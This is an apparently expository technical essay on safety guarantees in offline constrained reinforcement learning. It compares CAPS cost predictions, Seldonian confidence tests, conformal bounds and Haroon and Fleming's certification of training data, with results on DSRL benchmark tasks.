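Chemingui and colleagues report costs for CAPS on all 38 DSRL tasks. The version in their main results has one policy that maximises reward and one that minimises cost. In each state, both policies propose an action. CAPS rejects any action whose predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget, then takes the allowed action with the highest predicted reward. If it rejects both, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost.

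The original CAPS takes its predictions from the critics it trained alongside the policies. Chemingui and colleagues also tried predictions from fitted Q evaluation.

| Source of predictions | Tasks within the limit (of 38) | Average normalized reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original critics for reward and cost | 34 | 0.41 |
| Fitted Q evaluation for reward, original critic for cost | 33 | 0.39 |
| Fitted Q evaluation for both | 34 | 0.31 |

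Using fitted Q evaluation for reward made little difference. Using it for cost as well made CAPS too cautious, because the predicted costs of actions often exceeded the limit. The circling car in Bullet-Safety-Gym used 14% of its permitted cost instead of 65%, and its reward fell from 0.69 to 0.18.

Chemingui and colleagues suspect estimation errors, and conclude that current off-policy evaluation isn't reliable enough to ensure safety. But the two predictions also estimate different costs. The original critic predicts the cost of taking one action and then following the cautious policy. Fitted Q evaluation predicts the cost of following the proposing policy for the rest of the episode. If the remaining budget is 10, one fast step followed by cautious driving might cost 4, and driving fast to the end 30. Even a perfectly accurate fitted Q evaluation would then reject an action that the original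 critic rightly allows. The experiment would be stronger evidence of estimation error if it compared the predictions with costs measured in the simulator.

### Returning a policy only if a bound holds

Many algorithms have safety proofs, but these usually depend on quantities that can't be determined from a log. Chemingui and colleagues prove that if the limit is achievable and the cost predictions are exact, CAPS's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most Tε, where ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between the states that one action could lead to. With T = 1,000 steps, an ε of only 0.05 allows an excess of 50.

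High-confidence methods use a statistical test instead. Thomas et al. (2019) set out a general framework for such methods in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user defines what counts as undesirable behaviour, and the designer has to supply an algorithm that limits the probability of returning a solution that behaves that way. Thomas calls these algorithms Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon, as UMass Amherst reported. For a cost limit, the requirement is

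$$\Pr\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_D}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa\Big]\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where π_D is the policy that the algorithm returns for the log D, and δ is the accepted probability of error. Refusing to return a policy counts as meeting the requirement.

A typical algorithm splits the log in two. It uses one part to train a candidate policy and the other to calculate an upper confidence limit on the candidate's cost. If this limit is at most κ, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

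The upper limit is only useful if the cost estimate is precise. In the overtaking example, each recorded drive contributes either 0 or 125 × 160 = 20,000 to the weighted average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, would require about 6 million recorded drives to show with 95% confidence that the cost is at most 10, even if every one of them had zero cost. If the drives came from the new policy itself, each would cost at most 160, and the same bound would require 384 drives. Tighter bounds need fewer drives, but none can make up for a log that contains no overtaking.

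Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If an operator tests 20 unsafe candidates at δ = 0.05 and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. Testing each candidate at δ/20 keeps this probability below 5% but makes each test harder to pass.

Conformal methods put an interval around the outcome of a single episode instead of the average. If an operator sorts 99 test episodes from the new policy from lowest to highest cost, the next episode is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. Its cost therefore has at least a 90% probability of being no higher than that of the 90th test episode. This bound is close to what a passenger would want to know, and it holds for any cost distribution.

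When the episodes come from another policy, the method has to weight each one by how likely the new policy is to produce it. Haroon and Fleming cite a 2022 method by Taufiq and colleagues that does this for contextual bandits, where each episode has a single decision. Extending this directly to 1,000 decisions would again require multiplying 1,000 ratios. If few recorded episodes resemble the new policy's behaviour, the interval may be too wide to be useful.

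### A certificate for the training data

Haroon and Fleming avoid off-policy evaluation by testing the training data instead of the policy. They select trajectories that look safe, check a random sample of labels, and train a policy on the selection by behaviour cloning. The method requires comparisons of short clips and, for 200 trajectories, a label for whether the total cost was over the limit. It doesn't require the cost of individual steps.

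1. **Scoring.** A neural network V assigns a number to each state. It learns from pairs of clips labelled only with which one is safer, using the model

$$\Pr[\text{clip 1 is safer}]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\sum_t V(s_t^{2})-\sum_t V(s_t^{1})\big)} .$$

   A trajectory's score is the average of V over its states.

2. **Labelling.** The method draws 200 trajectories at random from the whole dataset, and someone labels each as over or under the cost limit.

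3. **Testing.** The method begins with the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores. It tests whether the labels rule out an unsafe share above a target α, accepting a 10% probability of error. If the selection passes, the method tests a larger one, and continues up to the top 70%. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.

4. **Refusal.** If the first selection fails, the method issues no certificate. It falls back on a cautious selection, whose size depends on a lower confidence limit for the share of safe trajectories in the dataset.

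Suppose a dataset has 2,000 trajectories, 200 of them labelled, and the first selection contains 300. About 30 of the selected trajectories will then be labelled. With α = 25%, the selection misses the target if at least 76 of its 300 trajectories are unsafe. If exactly 76 were unsafe, a random 30 would have an 8% chance of including four or fewer unsafe ones and an 18% chance of including five or fewer. The selection therefore passes only if at most four of its labelled trajectories are unsafe.

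This makes the test strict. A selection whose true unsafe share is 10% would pass 83% of the time, but one at 20%, which also meets the target, would pass only 24% of the time.

The guarantee requires the 200 trajectories to be a random sample, but it doesn't require the scores to be accurate. Poor scores lead to more refusals, because the selection then contains more unsafe trajectories.

With α = 25%, the method certified a selection in four of 15 DSRL tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, and the level 1 Goal tasks for the Point and Car robots. With α = 5%, it certified none. The results also depend on which trajectories are sampled. Haroon and Fleming derived a formula for the probability of certification and confirmed it by repeating the draw many times.

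| Task | Probability of a certificate, 200 labels | Probability of a certificate, 400 labels | Upper bound on the chance that a certificate is false, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal level 1 | 65% | 93% | 15% |
| Walker2d, Velocity | 50% | 81% | 20% |
| Car, Goal level 1 | 34% | 59% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah, Velocity | 23% | 40% | 43% |
| Swimmer, Velocity | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| Hopper, Velocity | 0% | 0% | – |

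The last column follows from the wording of the guarantee. The 10% limit applies to the probability that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is false. Dividing 10% by the probability that the method issues a certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that a certificate an operator has received is false. If certificates are rare, most of them could be false. On the Ant's Velocity task, the method certified a selection in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were false.

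More labels help only if some selection meets the target. For the Hopper, even the highest-scoring trajectories include too many unsafe ones, so refusal is correct no matter how many labels the operator collects.

In these experiments, the clip comparisons came from DSRL's cost labels rather than from human labellers. Haroon and Fleming also simulated labelling errors, which made the selections less pure but caused no false certificates.

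### Why certified data can still produce an unsafe policy

The certificate limits the share of unsafe trajectories in the training data, but it does not directly limit the policy's cost. For the Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the 25% target, but the policy's average cost was 58.9, nearly three times the limit of 20. This selection came from the fallback and so had no certificate, but certifying it would not have changed the policy.

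A policy trained to copy only safe trajectories can still exceed the cost limit, partly because copying errors can take it to states outside the selected data. BC-Safe, which copies only safe trajectories, exceeded the limit for the Swimmer.

Strict selection can make copying harder by leaving too little data. When Haroon and Fleming kept a larger share of the Swimmer trajectories, the average cost fell to 14.6. The cost of the original policy varied so widely across the five training runs that chance may explain part of the difference.

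Even a perfect copy could exceed the limit, because the labels don't record how unsafe a trajectory is. If 14.5% of the trajectories had a cost of 150 and the rest had none, the average would be 21.8, above the Swimmer's limit. At the 25% target, the average would be 37.5.

A policy can also lack a certificate and still meet the limit. The policies stayed within it in 12 of the 15 tasks, although only four had a certificate. One reason is that a trajectory just over the limit counts as fully unsafe, even though it barely affects the average cost.

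How pure the data must be also depends on the learning algorithm. Haroon and Fleming trained CDT on selections from the four certified tasks, and all 36 policies stayed within the limit. With α = 40%, CDT exceeded the limit on at least one selection in every navigation task, while behaviour cloning stayed within it on 22 of 24 selections across the eight tasks that could be certified at that level. Behaviour cloning imitates the majority of the data, but CDT targets high returns, which often come from the remaining unsafe trajectories.

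To certify the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming ran them in the simulator and calculated an upper confidence bound on their expected cost. This bound was below the cost limit for every training run in 10 of the 15 tasks. This is a stronger guarantee for the policy than a certificate for its data, but it requires test runs, which an operator with only a log can't perform.
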